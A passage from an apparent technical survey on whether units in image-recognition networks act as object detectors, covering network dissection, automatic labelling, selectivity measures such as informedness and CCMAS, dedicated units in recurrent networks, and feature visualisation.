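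They then tested each unit on 13,026 photographs of faces and 23,974 other pictures. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counted a picture as a face if the unit's activation exceeded the threshold, and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. Always answering "no face" would have been correct for 64.8%, so the unit made about half as many errors. The best of 100,000 simple templates, each a patch cut from a training picture, reached 74%.

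The same network had one unit that detected human bodies with about 77% accuracy and another that detected cat faces with about 75%, again against a baseline of 64.8%. The cat unit therefore eliminated less than a third of the errors made by guessing. All these figures are slightly inflated because Le and colleagues chose the best unit and its threshold on the same pictures they used to score it.

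To test invariance, Le and colleagues shifted and rescaled ten pictures of faces and used ten sequences of a head turning in depth. The face unit's average response remained strong under all three changes. But ten faces are a small sample, and an average can hide individual faces that the unit missed. In a more informative control experiment, they removed every training frame in which a standard face detector found a face, and the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the level of the simple templates. The unit had evidently learned to detect faces from those in the training frames, although none were labeled.

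### Objects in networks trained to name scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One was trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. The other was trained, without object labels, to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

They first examined which objects the scene network relied on. They took a picture that the network classified correctly and removed one object or surface at a time, always the one that mattered least to the classification, until the network misclassified the picture. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom pictures, but the walls remained in only 28%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the simplified bookstore pictures.

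To find units that responded to such objects, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 pictures that activated each unit most, cropped to the region the unit responded to. The workers named the common theme, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and classified it as a colour, texture, surface, part, object or scene. The researchers kept a unit if more than 75% of its pictures fitted the theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer passed.

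Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 141 detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular kind of lamp, so none of them represented lamps in general. The people units differed in the size of the people they responded to most strongly or in what those people were doing.

The network trained on ImageNet had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, such as legs. Many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so this is less surprising than finding object units in the scene network, which was trained only to recognize scenes. Its lamp units developed because they helped with that task. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on objects.

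Zhou and colleagues compared two explanations for which objects had detector units. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which the object was the most informative clue. An object's usefulness for identifying scenes therefore seems to matter more than its frequency.

### A direct test for grandmother cells

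The crowd workers had judged only the 60 pictures that activated each unit most. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, had already explained that such pictures can't show that a unit is a grandmother cell, because a unit whose ten best pictures all show cats may not respond to other cats. They therefore tested each unit on all the pictures in a class and on all the pictures outside it.

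Their network was again AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a separate collection of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects from 20 classes. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, they took the highest activation within each box and ranked all the objects by it. They scored the ranking by its average precision. For cats, this is computed by going down the ranking, noting at each cat what share of the objects so far are cats, and averaging those shares. If there are three cats and they come first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92. A grandmother cell for cats would respond more strongly to every cat than to any other object, so it would score 1.

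Agrawal and colleagues found units that resembled grandmother cells for only a few classes (bicycles, people, cars and cats). For most classes, even the best units also responded to many other objects when the threshold was set low enough to detect a modest share of the class.

They also measured how many units it takes to recognise a class. They trained a classifier that used a weighted sum of all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and then trained new classifiers on only the top one, two, three, five and so on. These are the results for some of the classes:

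| Class | Units needed for half of full performance | Units needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| person | 1 | 15 |
| cat | 2 | 20 |
| dog | 2 | 30 |
| car | 3 | 30 |
| bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| bird | 15 | 80 |
| cow | 15 | 100 |
| sofa | 25 | 100 |

A single unit provided half of the performance for people, but even people needed 15 units to reach 90%. Dogs needed only two units for half of the performance, yet Agrawal and colleagues did not report a grandmother-like unit for dogs. That would make sense if each dog unit covers only some dogs, as each lamp unit covers only some lamps. The numbers in the table may be somewhat too high, since ranking units by weight doesn't always find the smallest set that works.

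Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the layer has a few grandmother-like units but mostly uses a distributed code. As further evidence, they noted that the 50 most useful units for one class overlapped little with the 50 most useful for another. This evidence is weaker, because the overlap would also be small if each class had its own group of dedicated units.

### Network dissection

Crowd workers are slow, and they may describe the same unit in different words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a collection of pictures called Broden, in which most of the labels apply to particular pixels. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For a given unit, the method works as follows:

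1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture, interpolating between the grid points, and mark the area where the activation is above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area M with the region L that people labelled with a concept, and compute their intersection over union (IoU) across all pictures.
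5. Repeat this for every concept and keep the one with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The score divides the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one of them:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose dogs cover 10,000 pixels across the collection, a unit's marked area covers 5,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both. The union is 10,000 + 5,000 − 1,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000 / 14,000, or about 0.07. The unit counts as a dog detector, although four fifths of its marked area lies outside dogs and it misses nine tenths of the dog pixels.

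So the cutoff is lenient, but it is still well above chance for a concept that covers 1% of all pixels, where a marked area placed at random would score only about 0.003. A useful detector may also score low for reasons that have little to do with selectivity, such as a grid too coarse to trace an outline or a response to only one part of the object. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

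Broden's vocabulary also limits the method, because a unit can't get a label that Broden doesn't contain. Broden splits compound labels, so a pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat" and as "leg". The method would therefore compare a unit for dog heads with all dog pixels and with all head pixels, but never with dog heads alone. As a result, the method could underrate the kind of unit that *Zoom In* describes.

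### Which layers and networks have the most detectors?

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives unit counts for the five convolutional layers of AlexNet trained on scenes. The counts are based on descriptions that some people wrote and others confirmed. The last column shows how often raters accepted the automatic label for those units.

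| Layer | Units with a confirmed description | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 71% |

The remaining units responded to materials or whole scenes. Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate from the third on. For units in the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions.

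In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had detectors for the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. The best bus and aeroplane units in ResNet and DenseNet scored above 0.25. If the marked and labelled areas were the same size, a score of 0.25 would mean that 40% of each overlapped the other.

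Some of the units that best matched their labels also responded to other things. In a version of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) trained on scenes, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets.

The training data largely determine what the units detect. When Zhou, Bau and their colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, two of its dog units became detectors for horses and cows, and a unit for white dogs became one for waterfalls. Retraining a scene network on ImageNet turned several units into dog detectors. In both cases a little over half of the layer's 256 units kept their concept. Networks that learned from tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture units but few object units. Labels seem to help a great deal, but they aren't necessary, since Le and colleagues' face unit emerged without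 them.

### An aeroplane unit in a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that had been trained to recognise 365 types of scene. A second network marked the regions instead of human labellers, and the threshold let through 1% of positions instead of 0.5%. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched 25 parts, the most of any layer, but only 28 classes of object.

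Unit 150 in the last layer matched aeroplanes, with an IoU of 9%. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but no aeroplanes, and some pictures of those scenes contained no planes. To check that the unit detected the planes and not just their usual surroundings, Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which has classes for airliners and warplanes. A single threshold on the unit's activation separated these two classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

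Balanced accuracy averages the share of planes above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it, so guessing scores 50%. The unit's score is good evidence that it also distinguishes planes from other things in new pictures. But planes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so even a modest rate of false alarms would leave far more non-planes than planes above the threshold.

Bau and colleagues also found object units in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. One layer had 19 units that matched whole objects and 41 that matched parts. These units help to draw the objects. They aren't detectors in the usual sense, because they become active before the picture exists. Bau and colleagues also removed units from both kinds of network to test whether the network uses a unit, not just whether the unit matches a word.

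### Automatic labels for newer networks

Network dissection requires a person or another program to mark regions in pictures. A later method, CLIP-Dissect, avoids this step by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to score how well a text fits an image. CLIP-Dissect scores every word in a long list against every test picture, then labels each unit with the word that best fits the pictures that activate it most.

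Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used it to survey four vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Each had 12 layers of 768 units, and the list contained 20,000 common English words. Colours dominated the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, animals and plants dominated. In one network, 19 units in the first layer were labelled "green". Small receptive fields don't force the early units to be simple, because even the first layer of a vision transformer can combine information from the whole picture.

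Dorszewski and colleagues kept a unit's label only if it fitted better than the average for that layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 labelled units per layer, or about two fifths of the units. A cutoff at the average keeps something like half of the units in almost any layer, however good or bad the labels are, so the count doesn't show that two fifths of the units have a clear meaning. The researchers acknowledge that this rule hides differences between layers and between networks.

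The labels also depend on details of the method. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that putting "a photograph of a" before each concept consistently made the labels more faithful.

### How researchers check the labels

The usual check is to show people a unit's top pictures and ask whether the label fits, but a label that is too broad can also pass. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with an imaginary unit that responds only to pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit responds to the first three. Both "pet" and "animal" fit those three pictures, so the check gives both labels a perfect score. IoU, applied here to whole pictures, gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

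They then tested 18 measures more generally by taking a correct label and either removing it from half of the pictures that had it or adding it to as many wrong pictures as right ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including IoU and the correlation between label and activation. Judging a unit only by the pictures that activate it most failed the test, which weakens the evidence for many of the units that crowd workers labelled in 2014, since those labels may have been too broad.

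*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a unit by testing concepts in a loop. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a better concept, usually for ten rounds. For one unit, the process started from labels such as "pool table" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the language model proposed the final label for a quarter of the units, and the rest kept one of the ImageNet class names that the process started from.

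They checked the labels in three ways, on convolutional networks and vision transformers:

- **Generated pictures.** They measured how often a new generated picture of the labelled thing activated the unit more than a control picture did. The average was 95%, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect. But a unit for all cats would also pass this test with the label "black cat", and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the measure fails one of the sanity checks.
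- **Whole data sets.** They correlated each unit's activation with how well its label fitted each picture, as judged by another model. The average correlation was only about 0.05, although this was the best overall result of the four methods they compared.
- **Edited photographs.** They used an image editor to remove the labelled object and leave the rest of the scene. Without the volcano or the steam train, the matching unit's activation dropped almost to zero. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left traces that could have affected the unit themselves.

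The gap between 95% and 0.05 shows that a unit can respond strongly to clear pictures of a thing while its label predicts very little about how it responds to everything else. Errors by the model that judged the pictures may explain some of the gap, but a grandmother cell with the right label should score much higher. Zaigrajew and colleagues also warn that when a unit responds to several unrelated things, their search may follow only one of them.

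People can also judge labels across the whole range of activations, but this is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that checking one label for one unit against a full set of pictures would cost about $600. Raters were also wrong in about 13% of their judgements. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 pictures, a single rater with that error rate would find about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers therefore showed raters mainly the pictures that would affect the result most, and combined several ratings of each picture using Bayes' rule. This cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

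They used the procedure to compare the leading labelling methods on two vision networks. The method that did best overall describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat, rather than giving it a single name.

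## How reliable are these units when misses and false alarms are counted?

A label such as "bus" describes what a unit responds to, but not how many buses it misses or how often it responds to something else. Researchers have measured this reliability in several ways, and the same unit can score close to 1 on one measure and close to 0 on another. Much of the disagreement about object detectors comes from using different measures.

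### The measures and what they leave out

Most measures start with a threshold and count the unit as firing whenever its activation is higher. Three proportions then describe its errors:

hit rate H = share of the category's images that fire the unit

false-alarm rate F = share of all other images that fire the unit

precision P = share of the images firing the unit that belong to the category

Suppose 50 of 50,000 photographs belong to a certain class, as in ImageNet's validation set. Unit A fires for 40 of those 50 and for 490 of the other 49,950. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is about 1%, but only 40 of the 530 photographs it fires for belong to the class, a precision of 7.5%. The class is so rare that even 1% of the other photographs outnumber the hits by twelve to one.

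Unit B fires for only ten photographs, all of the right class, and misses the other 40 photographs of that class. Its precision is 100% and its false-alarm rate is zero, but its hit rate is only 20%. A researcher who looked at only the ten images that activate it most strongly would think it was a perfect detector. The 2014 crowd-worker tests had this weakness because they used only each unit's top 60 images.

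Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F). It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires equally often whether or not the object is present. Maximum informedness is its value at the best threshold.

D-prime, a measure from the psychology of perception, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For unit A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.0098) is −2.33, so d-prime is about 3.2. The formula assumes that activations follow bell curves of the same width in both groups, which is a poor assumption for units that output exactly zero for most images.

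The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve doesn't require a choice of threshold. The curve plots the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random image of the category activates the unit more than a random image outside the category, with ties counting as half.

These three measures depend only on H and F, so they don't account for how rare the category is. If half of the photographs showed the class, Unit A would get the same scores, but its precision would rise to about 99%.

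Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), also called the class selectivity index, compares the average activation for the class with the average for everything else:

CCMAS = (μ_class − μ_rest) / (μ_class + μ_rest)

A CCMAS score of 0.5 means that a unit's average activation for one class is three times its average across the other classes. Because CCMAS uses only averages, it doesn't measure how much the activations vary around them.

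Localist selectivity is the strict test for a grandmother cell. A unit passes only if every image of the class activates it more than any other image does. The gap between the lowest activation for the class and the highest activation for other images can serve as a score. Passing or failing doesn't show how close a failing unit came to passing, since a single stray image is enough to fail it.

If units A and B are simply on or off, with outputs of 1 or 0, they score as follows:

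| Measure | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0% |
| Precision | 7.5% | 100% |
| Maximum informedness | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| d-prime | 3.2 | undefined, as z(0) is infinite |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| CCMAS | 0.98 | 1 |
| Passes the localist test | no | no |

Both units have almost perfect CCMAS scores, although one fires mostly for images outside its class and the other misses most of its class. Gale and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, in which a unit scores 1 despite responding to only one image of a large class. CCMAS can also be too low, because a unit that responds more to every image of one class than to any other image can score as little as 0.06 if it is also quite active for the other images.

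### Butterfly units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues compared several of these measures on the same units. They ran ImageNet's training images through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers. For each measure, they used each unit's best score across all classes.

No unit passed the localist test. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. The selectivity measures were only weakly correlated across units, at 0.38 between precision and CCMAS and about 0.15 between maximum informedness and each of the other two. One unit had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans.

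The most selective units responded to Monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues show one of them in a jitterplot, a graph in which each dot is an image and its horizontal position gives the unit's activation. The vertical position is arbitrary and only keeps the dots apart. If the unit were a grandmother cell, the Monarch dots would form a separate cluster on the right. Instead, they were scattered from 0 to the maximum activation of 95.

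Of the unit's 60 strongest images, 59 showed Monarchs, so it meets the 75% standard used in the crowd-worker tests. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also ranked all the images by activation and measured what share of a class's images came before the first image of any other class. The best unit in the sample, another Monarch unit, scored 8%, whereas a grandmother cell would score 100%.

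A third Monarch unit had the highest maximum informedness, 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images that fired it at its best threshold were not Monarchs, and they call this share a false-alarm rate. The usual false-alarm rate is the share of non-Monarch images that fired the unit, and it can't have been above 9%, because H − F was 0.91 and H is at most 100%. The two figures differ so much because only one image in 580 showed a Monarch. Nine per cent of the other images is about 65,000, far more than the 1,241 Monarchs. Even with that many false alarms, non-Monarchs would make up only 98% of the images that fired the unit, so the published figure seems slightly too high. If half of the images had shown Monarchs, more than 90% of those that fired the unit would have been Monarchs.

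This unit therefore resembles unit A. It separates Monarchs from other things fairly well, but when it fires in a collection where Monarchs are rare, the picture probably shows something else. The aeroplane unit that Bau and colleagues presented as a detector had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, or an informedness of 0.71, which is lower than that of the Monarch unit that Gale and colleagues reject as a detector. The two groups disagree more about what counts as a detector than about how units behave.

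Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. At minimum, they required a detector to have a threshold at which hits outnumber misses and also outnumber false alarms. The Monarch units fail this standard at very strict thresholds because they miss too many Monarchs, and at the threshold of maximum informedness because too many other images activate them. These results make it unlikely that a threshold in between would meet both conditions, but they don't rule it out.

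### Bus units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

To check newer networks, Gale and colleagues tested 49 units that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 100 from each class, and counted the 300 pictures of school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses as buses.

In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) trained on ImageNet, the unit whose marked area best matched buses had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most. Buses still activated it about three times as much as other images on average. The highest count for any bus unit in that network was 58 buses in the top 100. In the networks trained on scenes, the highest counts were 53 for VGG-16 and 41 for GoogLeNet.

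None of the 49 units meets the 75% standard. A unit can evidently match the outlines of buses in one collection without picking out bus pictures in another. But buses made up only 0.3% of the test pictures, so a rate of 58 in 100 is nearly 200 times the rate expected by chance. The best units therefore carry a lot of information about buses, even though they are unreliable detectors.

### Dedicated units in networks that remember words

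Gale and colleagues found no units nearly as selective as the "grandmother cell" units reported in recurrent networks. The hidden layer of a recurrent network receives its own previous activations along with each new input, so it can retain earlier items. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained such networks to remember lists of words. Each word had three letters from an artificial alphabet of 30. The network received the words one at a time and then had to activate the output units for all of them together.

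Dedicated units avoid the superposition catastrophe because several can be active at once without ambiguity. If words are represented by overlapping patterns, the network must be able to distinguish the blends produced by every possible list. Thirty words can form 4,060 lists of three and more than two million lists of seven, even if order doesn't matter.

*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a thesis by a co-author of the AlexNet study, reports detailed results for networks with 200 hidden units. A unit counted as dedicated if the gap between its activations for one word or letter and its activations for everything else was more than half of its activation range. When networks had to remember lists of seven words from a vocabulary of 30, they developed dedicated units for 21 of the words on average. With a vocabulary of 300, there were more words than hidden units, and the networks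 developed units for letters instead. They developed about six letter units with lists of three words and 28 with lists of five or seven. Networks that handled one word at a time developed no dedicated units.

In a second study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) required the network to recall up to nine words in order and spell them out. Only networks trained on lists from the 300-word vocabulary developed letter units. One network had 33 of them, covering 23 of the 30 letters, although the required gap was now only a tenth of the range. One of these units was active for words containing K and inactive for all others. When networks had to remember only one word at a time, no dedicated units appeared with either vocabulary. Making the single-word task much harder, by cutting the hidden layer to as few as ten units, didn't produce any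 clearly dedicated units either, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain them.

The networks in the second study recalled lists from the 30-word vocabulary without dedicated units. Bowers and colleagues think that these networks resolved ambiguous blends by favouring familiar words. This would explain why they failed badly on lists of new words, whereas the network with letter units recalled new words almost as well as familiar ones. But the letter units were not always the only units representing their letters, since removing one made the network fail, on average, on only a quarter of the words containing its letter.

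Martin tried to repeat the 2014 result but could not. His networks failed to learn with settings close to the original ones, so he used others. After training, none of their units had a gap above half of the range, and longer lists did not produce more selective units. Networks with a more powerful type of recurrent unit, the LSTM (long short-term memory), recalled 98% of the seven-word lists from the larger vocabulary, compared with about 20% for the original networks, and did so without any dedicated word or letter units. The most selective unit in all of Martin's experiments, with a gap of 0.50, was in an untrained network with random weights.

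Martin could not reproduce the original settings, so his results do not refute the first study. They do show that a network can hold several words at once without dedicated units, and that a unit can look selective by accident. He also recorded units at every position in a list, while the 2014 study recorded them only with single words. Only about a third of the selective units in his first experiment kept the same preference throughout the list, so a unit that seems to detect the letter n may do so only in the first word.

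We also can't attribute the difference in selectivity between the recurrent networks and image networks such as AlexNet to the demands of memory alone. As Martin points out, every instance of a letter in these tasks is the same input pattern. Photographs of Monarchs differ in angle, lighting and background, so perfect separation is much harder for AlexNet to achieve. The recurrent networks were also much smaller, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge.

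### Does the label match the unit's category?

The AlexNet scores depend on the assumption that any category a unit detects is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A perfect grandmother cell for dogs would fire equally for all dogs, but ImageNet has no general dog class, so the procedure would score the unit on a single breed, such as huskies. The unit would fire for every husky but also for the other 119 breeds, which make up about 12% of the remaining classes. Its maximum informedness would be 0.88, and over 99% of the images that activated it would count as errors. The best Monarch unit has similar reported scores, so a unit with such scores could be either a poor detector of one class or a perfect detector of a wider one.

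However, the Monarch unit is probably not a perfect detector of butterflies in general. ImageNet has six classes of butterfly, so about one in six of the images that activate a perfect butterfly unit would show Monarchs, but only about one in a hundred of the images that activated the actual unit did.

Different measures suggest conflicting labels for one of AlexNet's convolutional units. Volunteers in the study by Gale and colleagues saw dogs in the computer-generated images for this unit, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". If the unit responded strongly to all dogs and weakly to everything else, that class should have been a breed of dog, so the wider category "dog" explains only some of the evidence.

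A unit's true category could also be narrower than its label, as it is for a unit that detects only left-facing dog heads. The first Monarch unit might likewise respond best to butterflies seen from above with open wings. But a unit with such a narrow category should respond strongly to some Monarchs and not at all to others, and the jitterplot shows activations for Monarchs spread over the whole range. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

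Martin gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and mice, in which one unit fires whenever a collar is visible, whichever animal is shown. The unit would score poorly for all three classes but would detect collars perfectly. Each image belongs to exactly one class, so researchers can test a unit on every class. They can't test it on every feature, because they can always propose another one or a combination, such as a collar seen outdoors. A poor score on every class therefore doesn't rule out that the unit detects some other category.

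But redrawing a category to fit whatever activates a unit explains little, as with the neuron that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. The bus test largely avoided this problem, because network dissection had supplied the label and Gale and colleagues merged all three bus classes. The units still did poorly. However, ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so if a bus unit responded to a bus in a street scene labelled "traffic light", the response would count as a false alarm.

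A unit can also score well on hits and false alarms by responding to something that accompanies the object rather than to the object itself. In one experiment, Martin trained small networks to classify handwritten digits. For some or all of the digits, he added four pixels at the top edge of the image, in a different place for each digit. Of 30,231 hidden units, 12 separated one digit perfectly from all the others, and that digit always had added pixels. Such a unit is a flawless detector of its digit by any measure based on hits and false alarms, but it may be responding mainly to the four pixels. Only tests with images that show the digit without the pixels, or the pixels without the digit, could determine which it responds to.

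## What can feature visualisation show about what a unit looks for?

Feature visualisation computes an image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly, instead of searching a collection for one. This can help separate what makes the unit respond from what merely appears alongside it. For one of Martin's digit units, for example, the computed image might contain the four added pixels and no digit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this separation as a main reason to compute images even when a data set has plenty of real ones.

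### How the algorithm works

During training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
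4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat the last three steps, usually hundreds or thousands of times.

Most versions also subtract a penalty for unnatural images, so the goal is to find the image

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the weight given to R(x). Each step replaces x with x + η∇[a(x) − λR(x)], where ∇ is the gradient and η is the step size.

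Researchers can maximise the activation at one position or the total over a whole channel. For an output unit, they can maximise either its raw score or the probability computed from all the scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images from the raw score. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "husky" is often to remove anything that suggests another class, which reveals little about what the husky unit responds to. Olah and colleagues add that the probability may be harder to optimise.

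### Why the result is noise, and how to prevent it

Without a penalty, feature visualisation produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but an important cause seems to be that many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which gives some pixels more influence than those next to them.

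Suppose a unit responds to the overall brightness of a row of four pixels, but uneven sampling gives the pixels weights of 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The gradient of its activation consists of the same four numbers, so ten steps of size 0.1 from zero produce a striped image with those pixel values and an activation of 5. A plain image with the same total brightness (1, 1, 1, 1) has an activation of only 4. Gradient ascent therefore produces stripes, although the unit is a brightness detector.

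One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences add up to 3 for the stripes and 0 for the plain image. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, the stripes score 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, which is lower than the plain image's score. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, because those are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels too.

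A second remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. If the row of pixels moves by one position half of the time, each pixel has a weight of 1.5 on some steps and 0.5 on others, which averages to 1, and the stripes disappear.

The third remedy adjusts the strengths of the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier components) instead of its pixels, scaled so that coarse and fine waves carry equal energy. It also separates colours that usually vary together. This leaves the peaks of the objective where they were, but changes the steepest direction and so which peak the search reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined it with random changes over 2,560 steps per image. Each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5%.

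The strongest remedy is a learned prior, usually a second network, called a generator, trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. The search then adjusts only those numbers. The images look much more like photographs, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. Gale and colleagues used generated images when they asked volunteers whether AlexNet's units had a common theme, so this uncertainty affects their results.

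The method has developed largely by adding these remedies. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic idea in 2009, with hardly any constraint on the image. In 2015, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi added the penalty on neighbouring pixels, and Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues added random shifts. Anh Nguyen and colleagues introduced the generator in 2016.

### Several images for one unit

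A single image can show only one of the things that activate a unit. To find others, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compute several images together and reward them for being different. For each image they calculate a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the two channels' activations multiplied together. The table records which patterns occur together, wherever they are in the image. The diversity term is

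C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same proportions. The algorithm maximises C along with the activations.

Varied images changed the interpretation of one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1. The single image had two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but all had a fur-like texture. The real photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responded to fur. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

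The varied images for one unit in a later layer showed several kinds of ball. Those for another unit showed the faces of cats and foxes but also cars, which makes it a well-known candidate for a unit with unrelated functions. The diversity term can also mislead, because pushing the images to differ sometimes adds things unrelated to the unit, such as extra eyes.

### What the image establishes

Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, because everything in the image was added to make the unit respond more. This is an advantage over photographs, in which a dog usually appears with other things, such as a collar, a lawn or an owner. But the argument strictly holds only if the unit's activation is the sole influence on the image. Penalties, generators and diversity terms also affect what appears.

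The image also shows only what activates the unit most strongly. Suppose a unit has an activation of 100 for an impossible picture full of snouts, 20 for real dogs and 20 for real bears. The computed image would suggest a dog detector, although the unit's activation doesn't distinguish real dogs from real bears. The image doesn't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate either.

Computed images can reveal things that no photograph in the collection contains. If someone has secretly trained a network to label any picture with a certain sticker as a goldfish, ordinary test photographs won't expose this unless some include the sticker. A search that builds images from scratch might produce the sticker.

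### Can people use the images to predict a unit's behaviour?

If these images explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it will respond to a new picture. Researchers tested this in 2021 with units from InceptionV1. They showed volunteers reference images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs activated it more. Volunteers chose correctly 82% of the time with computed reference images, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 92% with photographs as references, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. When volunteers saw only one reference image, they scored 65% with a computed image and 73% with a photograph.

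The test favours photographs, because the new pictures came from the same kind of collection and probably resembled them. A second experiment from 2021 therefore tested whether people understood which part of a picture mattered. Volunteers saw two copies of one photograph, each with a patch covering a different area, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
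|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Computed images | 68% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 66–67% |

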